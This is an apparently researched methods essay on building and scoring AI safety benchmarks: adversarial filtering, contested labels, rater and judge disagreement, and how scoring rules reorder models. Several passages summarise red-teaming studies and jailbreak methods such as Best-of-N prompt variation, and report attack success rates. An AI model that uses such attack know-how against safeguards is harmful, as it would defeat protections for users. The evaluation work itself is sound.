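The unreasonable share of 18% to 43% for the four smaller judges comes from the half-ambiguous sample of ASSEBench, so it needs converting to the natural share of about 10%. Suppose 30 of every 100 changed verdicts in the balanced sample fall on clear records and 70 on ambiguous ones. Moving to the natural share raises clear records from 50% to 90% of the total, so each change on a clear record counts 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times. Each change on an ambiguous record counts 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 times. The share of changes on clear records becomes

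(30 × 1.8) / (30 × 1.8 + 70 × 0.2) = 54 / 68 ≈ 79%

The same calculation turns 18% into 66% and 43% into 87%. The total number of changes falls from 100 to 68 because there are now fewer ambiguous records, which change more often. In the full benchmark, most of the instability affects records with an undisputed label, but someone who read only the original figure would conclude that most of it affects records whose label was debatable anyway.

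The answer depends on the natural share. That share is about 18% among ASSEBench's safety records, from which the sample came, and using it turns 30% into 66% instead of 79%.

The published percentages also don't quite fit the calculation. The changes that Weng and colleagues do not call unreasonable include some on clear records where the rewrite slightly altered the policy, for example from "must not" to "should avoid". If 20 of the 70 other changes were of this kind, clear records would account for 50 changes in the balanced sample and 90% of all changes at a natural share of 10%. In the other direction, the team treats 18–43% as an upper limit, because moving an exception might change which rule seems most important. Without the rewrites that move an exception, the range is 15–34%. An exact figure would require separate counts for each type of record and rewrite.

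## Controlled experiments on items chosen by testing them against a model

When most models pass a benchmark, its builders often make it harder by testing items against an adversary model and keeping those the model gets wrong. In adversarial filtering, they start from a labelled set and remove the items the adversary gets right. In adversarial collection, people write new items, see the adversary's answer to each one, and revise the item until the answer is wrong. An answer counts as wrong whenever it contradicts the gold label, which happens more often where the label is doubtful. Both methods can therefore unintentionally fill a test with contested items.

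### How failures concentrate contested items

Suppose a source of 1,000 items is 10% contested, and a guard model errs on 5% of the clear items and 45% of the contested ones. It gets 45 of the 900 clear items wrong and 45 of the 100 contested ones. A builder who keeps only its failures ends up with 90 items, half of them contested. In general, if a share s of the source is contested and the adversary errs on a fraction a of clear items and b of contested ones, the contested share of its failures is

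sb / (sb + (1 − s)a)

A better adversary usually raises this share, because it can improve a lot on clear items but only a little on contested ones, where the highest achievable accuracy is low. If its error rates fall to 1% and 40%, it fails on 9 clear items and 40 contested ones, so 82% of the test is contested.

Selecting items the adversary gets wrong also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose the gold label goes against the rater pool's majority on a third of the contested items, and the adversary's mistakes are unrelated to the label mistakes. An error rate of 45% then means that the adversary gives the pool's majority answer on 65% of contested items. In about 22 of its 45 contested failures, it gave that answer and was marked wrong because the label differed. Among clear items, if nine tenths of the pool agree on each one, a majority of five votes will give the wrong label on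 about eight of the 900. An adversary that judges those eight correctly adds all of them to its 45 apparent errors.

The adversary scores 0% on the 90 items because only items it got wrong were included. An equally accurate model with independent errors would score 75%. The test therefore cannot compare the adversary with other models, and it probably understates the accuracy of closely related models, which tend to make the same mistakes.

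### AFLite with 18 adversary models

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied these effects on four language-understanding datasets, none of which concerned safety. MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The 18 models came from families such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa and had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

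The team used AFLite, an existing filtering algorithm, with each of the 18 models in turn as the adversary. It works as follows:

1. Train the adversary on a small part of the task's training data, then use it to convert every training and evaluation item into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random part of the training items.
3. Have the classifiers predict the labels of all evaluation items and of the training items they have not seen. An item's predictability score is the fraction of predictions that match its gold label.
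4. Remove every evaluation item with a score of 0.75 or more. Remove the most predictable training items as well, up to a fixed number.
5. Repeat with the remaining items until a round finds too few predictable training items, or until the training set reaches a target size.

The original version of AFLite filters a whole dataset before the split into training and test items. Phang and colleagues changed it so that the classifiers never train on evaluation items. They ran this version three times per adversary, then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set.

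Stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI evaluation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Random guessing would score 33%. Scores fell less on the two multiple-choice datasets, where most models stayed well above chance.

The ranking of the models changed from one adversary to the next. With the strongest adversaries, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, so a few items could move a model several places. On the multiple-choice datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order varied. Phang and colleagues point out that some of this variation is expected, because models that are close to guessing will rank almost at random. Even so, a builder cannot rely on the ranking to tell which model is better.

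Almost every model also dropped in the ranking on the set filtered with its own pretrained version, usually by several places, and none rose. Noise alone does not explain this pattern, because random reshuffling would push models near the bottom up as well as models at the top down. The tested models had been trained separately from the adversaries, so sharing a pretrained base was enough to put a model at a disadvantage.

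MNLI and SNLI include five human votes per evaluation item, so the team could check whether the filter picked items that people disagree on. The table shows the average share of votes that match the gold label.

| Evaluation items | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Removed in the first round by the strongest adversary | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| All items | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Left after filtering with the weakest adversary | 87.2% | 85.8% |
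| Left after filtering with BERT-Base | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| Left after filtering with the strongest adversary | 73.2% | 73.2% |

A gold label needs at least three of the five votes, so the lowest possible agreement is 60%. An average of 73.2% means that at least 34% of the remaining items had a bare majority. In the MNLI data that Elangovan and colleagues analysed, only 16% had so little agreement. The votes do not show whether the remaining items are ambiguous, mislabelled or easy for a careless person to get wrong.

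Phang and colleagues also examined two datasets that people had written to fool a model. In the second and third rounds of ANLI, an inference dataset, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most of the tested models scored at chance on those items, a few of the largest did better, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. AdversarialQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, became harder as its writers tried to fool stronger models. The team drew no firm conclusion about adversarial collection because they had so few adversary models to compare.

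### Failures caused by wrong labels

Low agreement suggests that some failures come from bad labels, but it does not show how many. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counted them for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with one label each. Two earlier projects had relabelled its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could use any rule to select images that models failed on and check which ones had a wrong label.

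11.1% of the original labels were wrong, according to the main relabelling. The share was 28% among images that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. Those 1,892 images included about a fifth of all mislabelled images, but less than 2% of correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of them were the kind of image a builder hopes to find, which has a correct label and a single object that no model named correctly.

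A mislabelled image is not necessarily contested, so Guo also looked at VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures with ten human answers each. Guo counted an official answer as disputed if fewer than half of the ten people had given it. Disputed answers were more common among questions that models failed, much as wrong labels were in ImageNet. A curve fitted to the ImageNet results predicted the share of disputed answers to within 1.6 percentage points on average.

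Not all published benchmarks show the effect. ImageNet-Hard kept images that a model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops, and for 32% of those taken from ImageNet, none of the accepted labels is correct. For ImageNet-A, people picked clear pictures of single objects after the model test. One annotator found wrong labels on 10% of a sample (95% interval 5% to 16%), no more than in ImageNet. AdVQA, a set of questions written to defeat a model, had fewer disputed answers than VQA v2, the opposite of what Guo expected. Careful human selection may remove much of the effect, though these comparisons cannot isolate its contribution.

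Wrong labels may also affect rankings less than their frequency would lead one to expect. When Guo rescored models on the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard using corrected labels, the best model's accuracy changed by one point, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

Recent audits of text benchmarks give very different estimates of how often the benchmark is at fault. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 cases from three benchmarks and blamed the benchmark or its grader for 148 of them. After corrections, the models scored 85% to 95%, so there were few real model errors to find. *HLE-Verified* (2026) rechecked Humanity's Last Exam, which its builders had assembled from questions that models failed. The team verified 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used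 a model with web search to check 998 cybersecurity questions on which other models had disagreed with the answer key. It found the key wrong on 23.8% and right on 65.4%. The paper does not apply the 23.8% to the full benchmarks because the questions were not a random sample. None of these audits measured safety, but they show that a model's failure is weak evidence that an item is hard unless someone checks the label.

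### Safety datasets selected with a model

The AIMS dataset in *Paved with True Intents* is a recent safety example. According to the paper's detailed account, the team trained three classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardMix and kept prompts from the rest if the classifiers' average probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. Another passage instead describes the prompts as errors of a strong guard model. The difference matters because a rule based on uncertainty doesn't use the gold label, so it can collect contested prompts without favouring those with wrong labels.

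Six students rated the selected prompts without seeing the original labels. They agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.55) on the 225 prompts that more than one of them rated. They changed 15.2% of all labels from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. To test the new labels, the team trained the same classifier on the same prompts with the original labels and with the new ones. The new labels raised its average F1 on other safety data from 0.800 to 0.811.

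The team concludes that the new labels are better for training, but the gain is small, and 1,050 of the 1,275 prompts have only one new rating. On a contested prompt, one person's vote may be as doubtful as the label it replaces. The students rated only prompts from the uncertain range, so the 27.5% of labels that changed cannot be compared with the rate for ordinary WildGuardMix prompts.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware on its guard model, describes the company's review of 1,420 of the model's failures. Reviewers compared them with the written policy that Astroware had used to generate the model's training data, and classed 51.5% as benchmark mislabels, 45.6% as real errors and 2.9% as unresolved. Mislabels made up 77% of the prompts labelled harmful that the model had not flagged, but only 3% of the prompts labelled safe that it had flagged.

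One of the "mislabels" is a request for a joke about men, which the benchmark treats as harmful and Astroware's policy allows. HateCheck left out humour because people disagree about it, so this prompt may be contested rather than mislabelled. The review measures how often the benchmark conflicted with Astroware's policy, not how often independent raters would agree with the model. It also didn't correct prompts on which the model and the benchmark made the same mistake. The corrected rate of missed harm, 3.1% instead of 9.5%, may therefore be too low, although the report calls its corrections conservative.

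Hate-speech researchers have used adversarial collection for longer, and their results show that it does not always produce contested items. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators write about 40,000 posts over four rounds, trying to fool a classifier that the team retrained after each round. Three to five other annotators checked each original post that fooled the classifier in the second round. Krippendorff's alpha for the original posts was 0.815, so people can evidently write posts that fool a model but are clear to other people.

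In the third round, alpha fell to 0.55. The annotators now based their posts on real hateful material, and more of the posts expressed animosity (implicit or subtle abuse), which people tend to disagree about more. The classifier had also improved, so the figures do not show whether that or the new material caused the fall. Vidgen and colleagues sent disputed posts to experts, who reviewed 760 entries in the second round and 981 in the third.

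*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes a German hate-speech dataset of 10,996 examples, including translated examples and newspaper sentences that the team kept only because its model had misclassified them. Agreement varied between rounds but was generally high. This is plausible, since a model can wrongly flag a newspaper sentence that people find easy to judge.

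Agreement can also be low when items were not selected for model failure. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) used the predictions of five models to choose posts for rating. Its raters gave the same label 72% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.16. Their AC₁, a coefficient less sensitive to uneven label frequencies, was 0.58. Comparing coefficients across datasets is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of adversarial selection. A builder needs selected and unselected items from the same source, rated by the same people.

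### Items that change with the test settings

Builders also use models to choose items when they shorten a benchmark. They often keep the items with the highest discrimination, meaning those that strong models tend to get right and weak models tend to get wrong. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested whether results on such items are stable. Twelve open-weight models answered 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 settings, which varied the order of the options, the prompt format and the method of extracting the answer. On average, 85% of items were fragile for a given model, meaning that the model got them right under some settings and wrong under others. The accuracy of one model, gemma4-31b, ranged from 31% to 89%.

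This instability is different from rater disagreement, since the questions have fixed answer keys and the study used no human votes. A model may change its answer to a simple factual question when the order of the options changes, even though no person would dispute the answer. It may also give the same verdict under every setting on a prompt that divides raters. A builder who calls both kinds of item "unstable" will not know whether to fix the test settings or collect more ratings.

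Discriminating items were somewhat more fragile than others, with a correlation of 0.28. The 100 most discriminating items were fragile for 96% of models on average. On the full benchmark, four of the twelve models came first under at least one setting. That number rose to an average of 5.1 with 100 random items and 5.7 with the 100 most discriminating items. Most of the added instability therefore came from shortening the test, and choosing items by discrimination added a little more.

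Parupudi also reports that fragile items account for 95.7% of the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. They would account for about that share even if the gap were spread evenly over all the items, because items that are fragile for at least one of the two models make up about 96% of the benchmark for the average pair. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and models of up to 70 billion parameters, so its figures may not apply to guard models.

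In adversarial selection, fragility means that an adversary may fail under one setting by accident. A builder can keep only failures that persist under several settings, but these are also more likely to come from wrong labels, so the labels still need checking. When Guo required a classifier to fail on more random crops of each image, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.5 each time the number of surviving images halved.

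### Testing the safeguards

Using several unrelated adversaries spreads the penalty across model families. The effect on contested items depends on the rule for combining the adversaries' results. The table uses the earlier source of 900 clear and 100 contested items and assumes that each adversary independently errs on 5% of the clear items and 45% of the contested ones.

| Rule for keeping an item | Clear items kept | Contested items kept | Contested share |
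|---|---|---|---|
| A single adversary fails | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| At least one of three fails | 128 | 83 | 39% |
| At least two of three fail | 7 | 43 | 87% |
| All three fail | fewer than 1 | 9 | 99% |

Keeping an item only when every adversary fails leaves almost nothing except contested items, even though it looks like the most careful rule. The effect would be weaker in practice because real models share mistakes on clear items, but Guo's results also suggest this effect. Keeping an item when any adversary fails is safer, though the share of contested items is still nearly four times its natural level. Phang and colleagues, who suggested combining adversaries, also expected that this would not solve the problem of low agreement.

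Fresh ratings correct many of the bad labels. On the 45 contested failures in the example, the adversary scores 0% against the old labels but, because of regression to the mean, would score about 50% against the majority of five new raters. The builder should keep the items that the adversary now gets right, because removing them would select for failure a second time. Re-rating some items that the adversary originally got right also helps, because otherwise corrections can only improve its score.

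The new raters should not see the prediction of the model used to choose the items. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023) collected 10,668 image-label pairs that people expected a model to get wrong. Raters first judged whether the label fitted the image. A different group then saw the model's prediction for 8,326 of the pairs and judged whether it was correct. The outcome (a clear yes, a clear no or no two-thirds majority) changed for 35.8% of these pairs. Only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no, and the change of raters may explain part of the difference. Even so, the second task could easily have changed which pairs counted as contested.

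A random comparison sample shows how much the selection changed. If the same raters judge 300 random items from the source, they can estimate a natural share of 10% to within about 3.4 percentage points. Their judgements can also show whether relabelling changes more labels among the selected items than among the random ones, which AIMS could not establish. The selected set contains no items that the adversary got right, so the random sample is needed to compare the adversary fairly with other models and to estimate performance on the source. The random sample contains few difficult items, so it cannot replace the selected set.

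Finally, builders can report results by both model failure and rater agreement. In the example, the source divides as follows:

| Rater agreement | Adversary right | Adversary wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 855 | 45 |
| Contested | 55 | 45 |

The 45 clear items that the adversary got wrong are the best candidates for truly hard items. A second model's score on them shows whether it has the same weakness, while its score on the 45 contested failures depends heavily on the labels. Parrish and colleagues made this separation by setting aside the 38.5% of pairs without a two-thirds majority, then counting how many of six models got each remaining pair wrong. All six failed on 10.8% of these pairs, and none failed on 27.2%. *SQuARe* (2023), which presents a dataset of sensitive questions and responses, was stricter. It took only responses on which all raters agreed and looked among them for ones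 that confused a classifier, so that the material would be hard for the model but not for people.

This breakdown reduces the sample size. An accuracy near 50% on 45 items has a 95% margin of error of about ±15 percentage points. To find 200 clear items that this adversary gets wrong, a builder would have to start with about 4,400 labelled items and collect enough rater votes on each failure to tell the clear ones from the contested ones.

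## Observations of model responses: contested cases fall unevenly across models

Guard models tested on a fixed set of labelled items all classify the same contested items. Chat models write their own responses, so raters may disagree about far more responses from one model than from another. In that case, removing contested responses excludes more of one model's results than of the other's.

### One set of ratings, four unsafe rates

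Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 prompts. Raters agree that 50 of model A's responses are unsafe and disagree about another 50. They agree that 40 of model B's responses are unsafe and disagree about 200. The rest are clearly safe.

| Treatment of contested responses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 50 / 950 = 5.3% | 40 / 800 = 5.0% |
| Count them as safe | 5% | 4% |
| Count each as half unsafe | 7.5% | 14% |
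| Count them as unsafe | 10% | 24% |

Model B looks slightly safer under the first two rules and much less safe under the other two. The gaps under the first two rules are no larger than their standard error of about one percentage point, so they could easily be due to chance. The other two gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

Excluding contested responses gives the same unsafe rate as assuming that they are unsafe as often as the clear ones. For model B, that assumption would make only 10 of the 200 contested responses unsafe, although a sizeable share of raters called each of them unsafe. Model B has the lower unsafe rate only if fewer than one in 15 contested responses counts as unsafe.

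The choice of rule matters little when contested responses are rare. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two annotators found that fewer than 1% of the responses they checked were ambiguous. At that level, changing the rule could move a model's unsafe rate by less than one percentage point.

### Keeping only prompts with clear responses from every model

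A builder can also drop a prompt for all models if any model's response to it is contested. Every model is then scored on the same prompts, much as HateCheck kept its groups comparable by removing whole templates.

In the example, suppose model A's 50 contested responses all fall on prompts where model B's response is contested too. The builder keeps 800 prompts, and model B's rate stays at 5.0%. This also removes model A's clear responses to 150 other prompts. If none of those responses was unsafe, model A's rate rises to 50/800, or 6.3%. If 20 of them were unsafe, its rate falls to 30/800, or 3.8%, and model A now looks safer than model B.

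Using shared prompts makes the comparison fairer, but it still leaves out model B's 200 contested responses. It also makes each model's score depend on which other models are tested. Adding a third model with many contested responses would remove more prompts and could reverse the order of A and B. If ten models each had 10% contested responses, distributed independently across prompts, only 35% of the prompts would remain. Real models' contested prompts overlap more, so more prompts would remain, but they would still tend to be the easy ones.

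### Contested prompts and contested responses

The same prompt can lead to a harmful response from one model and a refusal from another, so a builder cannot avoid the problem by choosing contested prompts in advance. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, sent 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and had a judge label the responses. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 509 prompts (8.5%) led to a harmful response from at least one model. Of these, 159 led to a harmful response from exactly one model and 18 from all seven.

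Part of this gap comes from the definition of "malicious". In two of the four sources, it means an attempt to override a model's instructions, which need not involve harm. But the spread of failures across models does not depend on those labels. It shows that a list of difficult prompts poorly predicts which model will produce a harmful response.

Two people also labelled 1,050 of the responses, 150 from each model. They agreed on 92.6%, but most responses were plainly safe and therefore easy to agree on. One person called 161 responses harmful and the other 103. These figures imply that they agreed that 93 responses were harmful and disagreed on 78. The harmful rate in this sample is therefore 8.9% if only agreed cases count and 16.3% if disputed ones count too.

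The judge flagged 15.5% of the sample but only 3.7% of all responses, so the sample must contain a larger share of harmful material, and its rates do not describe the full collection. Kappa (0.66) was lower than a version that adjusts for label imbalance (0.85), as in other sets with uneven labels.

### Which models divided the raters

The most detailed human ratings by model come from Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Professional red teamers, who try to make a system misbehave, wrote 726 prompts, half text only and half with an image. Seventeen people rated the responses of four models from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), and twelve people later rated the responses of four successors. In total, they gave 82,256 ratings.

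The table shows three measures of agreement and the share of ratings at or above two grades. AC₂ is a version of AC₁ that gives partial credit when raters choose nearby grades.

| Model | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 19.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 | 26.6% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 | 10.7% | 5.7% |
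| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 19.1% | 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 62.4% | 53.4% |
| Pixtral Large | 46% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 54.9% | 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 60% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 38.6% | 30.9% |
| Qwen Omni | 67% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 33.9% | 26.9% |

Raters were most divided over GPT-5 and the two Claude models when agreement was measured by alpha, but over the Pixtral models when it was measured by exact agreement or AC2. Ford and colleagues explain that disagreements about Claude and GPT-5 were mostly between neighbouring grades, while those about Pixtral were often larger.

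Alpha also depends on the range of the ratings. Raters gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 a 1 or a 2 in 94% of cases, so chance alone would have produced little disagreement, and even small differences lowered alpha sharply. Pixtral's ratings covered the whole scale, so alpha could stay fairly high despite larger disagreements.

Some of the disagreement was probably about whether a response was a refusal, rather than how harmful it was. Raters who gave a 1 also marked whether the response was a standard refusal, and the agreement calculation probably treated refusals and other harmless replies as different grades. Only 10.7% of ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5 were above 1. Two raters can disagree on the five-point scale only if at least one of them gives a rating above 1, so at most 21% of rater pairs could have disagreed on that scale. Exact agreement was 64%, which implies that 36% of pairs disagreed.

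*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), the report on the first four models, supports this reading. More than half of the disagreements it reports about Claude Sonnet 3.5 were over whether a response was a refusal or a harmless reply. Both raters considered those responses safe, so a safety benchmark should not count them as contested. The report also gives Claude Sonnet 3.5 an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.28 in the other paper, although both papers describe 47,408 ratings in the first phase. Because the coefficient depends so much on how it was calculated, it is a weak basis for deciding which model's responses are ambiguous.

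The main finding about GPT also depends on whether the mildest harmful grade, 2 ("minor, negligible impact"), counts as a successful attack. Ford and colleagues report that attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o, and their success rates closely match the share of ratings at 2 or higher. If only grades 3 and above count, the rate is lower for GPT-5 (12.7%) than for GPT-4o (15.2%). Claude's rate rises between versions under either threshold.

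The two sets of models also appear to have had entirely different raters, since the statistical analysis lists 29 people, the sum of the 17 and 12 in the two phases. Use of grade 2 rose from 4% to 14% between the GPT models and from 5% to 11% between the Claude models. A second panel more willing to call a response mildly harmful could partly explain these increases, although use of the grade fell slightly between the Qwen models.

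### Ambiguous labels on weak models' output

Some benchmarks let the judge mark a response as ambiguous. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) examined this label for 26 small open models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. On most of the benchmarks, a judge gave each response 0 for harmful, 0.5 for ambiguous or 1 for safe. No people rated the responses, so the ambiguous label does not measure rater disagreement.

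HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful behaviour, scores a response 0.5 if the model neither complies nor explicitly refuses. The table shows results for four of the models under the rules from the earlier example.

| Model | Harmful | Ambiguous | Harmful rate, ambiguous excluded | Ambiguous as half harmful | Ambiguous as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1% | 26% | 1% | 14% | 27% |
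| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-2 Small | 1% | 86% | 7% | 44% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B | 3% | 92% | 38% | 49% | 95% |

Gemma looks safer than Qwen unless ambiguous responses count as harmful. DeepSeek looks safer than Qwen if ambiguous responses count as safe, but much less safe under every other rule. When DeepSeek's ambiguous responses are removed, its score is calculated from only 8% of the prompts.

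Shaik and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of a second judge, Llama 3.1 405B, for a subset of 16 models. The judges gave the same HarmBench label to 75% of responses. For 21%, only one judge chose "ambiguous", and for the remaining 4% the judges directly contradicted each other. Changing the treatment of ambiguous labels moved the average model across 7.4 ranks with GPT-4o as judge and 4.5 with Llama.

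Shaik and colleagues attribute these shifts to disagreement between the judges near the ambiguous boundary. But the rank ranges come from changing the scoring rule with the judge held fixed, so they do not measure the effect of switching judges. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short, obviously unsafe prompts, the judges contradicted each other more often (11%), yet changing the scoring rule moved models by only about one rank on average. GPT-4o called 6% of responses to these prompts ambiguous, compared with 55% on HarmBench.

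### Capability and apparent safety

Shaik and colleagues argue that ambiguous labels partly measure how capable a model is. Responses that were less fluent, less coherent or less related to the prompt were more often labeled ambiguous. Models trained to follow instructions received fewer ambiguous labels. Classifiers trained on the text features and labels of responses from 20 models predicted which responses from six other models would be labeled ambiguous, with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 83% on the two benchmarks.

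These correlations make sense, since a model that produces gibberish neither helps with a harmful request nor refuses it. They do not show that the judge was wrong, because "ambiguous" is the correct HarmBench label for gibberish. Human raters, however, might agree unanimously that gibberish is harmless and useless. A builder should therefore report failed responses separately from responses on which people disagree about harm. Merging the two would make it look as if the weakest models produce the most contested responses.

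An experiment with agents gives stronger evidence that models can look safer because they are less capable. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that operate a phone. Each of the 700 cases stops at a risky moment, such as a payment screen, and the model must choose the next action. The team classed each action as safe, unsafe or useless. When they removed the screenshots from a set of 200 cases, useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0% on average and unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%.

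The same problem affects rankings. AutoGLM 9B ranks slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on unsafe actions (9.5% of the main cases versus 10.4%), but it took the safe action only 19.0% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Gemini. Across the eight models, general skill at phone tasks correlated strongly with taking any relevant action (0.91) but weakly with choosing safely among relevant actions (0.24).

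Useless actions were not necessarily hard for people to classify. Two experts agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative outputs and 85.0% of 40 that the team considered borderline. The borderline sample is small, but it gives no sign of greater disagreement.

Shaik and colleagues propose multiplying a model's average score by the share of its responses that are not ambiguous. Under this adjustment, a model can score higher by complying with harmful requests than by responding ambiguously. GPT-2 Small averages 0.56 on HarmBench, and the adjustment reduces this to 0.08. If it had complied harmfully with every request that now gets an ambiguous response, its average would be 0.13, and the adjustment would not lower it. Reporting the harmful, ambiguous and safe rates separately avoids this problem.

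### Judge wording and borderline responses

Borderline responses can drive the reported failure rate even when a judge must choose between "harmful" and "not harmful". Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to the HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them with 12 different prompts that all used the same definition of harm. The study measures how the prompt's wording changes each model's failure rate, which the policy-rewording tests described earlier did not.

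The prompt's wording affected some models' harmful rates much more than others'. DeepSeek V3's rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. The wording also reversed the order of two models. GLM-5 had a harmful rate of 8.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 4.8% with one wording, but the rates were 15.0% and 16.8% with another. A benchmark that used only one of these prompts would not show that the order was uncertain.

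Most of the change came from requests involving copyright, such as reproducing a protected text. The harmful rate for these requests varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they could account for up to 9.9 points of the 11.9-point range in the average across all models. Zhang suggests that people would also dispute whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. This is plausible, but the study has no human labels to confirm it or to show which prompt wording is most accurate.

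*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with people. The team attacked four models with five methods, used one judge to flag harmful responses, and had people rate 6,642 of the flagged responses from 1 to 5. A rating of 3, for partial compliance with significant caveats, was enough to count as harmful. According to the published counts, people rated 1,437 responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, although the paper swaps the two percentages. By these counts, only 22% of these flagged responses were harmful.

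The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely the judge is to raise at least one false alarm. One method, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and counts as successful if the judge flags any response. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, and its errors were independent, this attack would almost always appear to succeed, even against a model that never complied. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the results were corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

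The team then tested four other judges on a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses. Their accuracy was often close to 50% and varied with the model that wrote the responses. For direct requests, for example, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. This difference could make one model look safer than another when both behave the same.

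The judges did no better than chance on a selected set of responses, and this result may not hold for ordinary ones. Every harmless response in the test had already misled one judge, and judges tend to share mistakes. The selection removed the plain refusals that judges usually recognise, much as adversarial filtering removes items that are easy for a model. The remaining responses can still determine the measured success of an attack.

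### When judges agree and people do not

Model judges often agree with one another more than people do, so using their disagreement to find contested responses may miss some that people would dispute. It does cost much less than collecting human ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol report higher agreement (alpha) among nine language models than among human raters on nine of ten questions about the same comments. On whether a comment was hate speech, alpha was 0.86 among the models and 0.66 among the human raters.

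In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three models that read the same detailed definitions also reached unanimous verdicts on HarmBench conversations more often than three people did, in all three harm categories examined. Some of that consistency may be useful, because the study found systematic human mistakes among the disputed cases. But models that agree can also share a bias. *StereoTales* (2026), which compared how harmful 23 models and people judged stereotypes to be, found that the models agreed with one another more than people did, but that Gemini and Gemma models consistently rated harm too low.

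Judges and people can have similar overall agreement but find different responses difficult. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of verdicts about model responses, and a judge agreed with people on 86.7%. These figures don't show whether the judge's mistakes fell on contested responses or on clear ones. The difference matters because in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were nearly unanimous on some types of request but still usually contradicted the human labels.

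To estimate the contested share, people therefore have to rate a random sample that covers every model and includes responses on which all judges agree. With 200 responses per model, a contested share of 20% would have a 95% margin of error of about ±5.5 percentage points. Given enough ratings per response, that sample size would be enough to distinguish model A from model B in the opening example.
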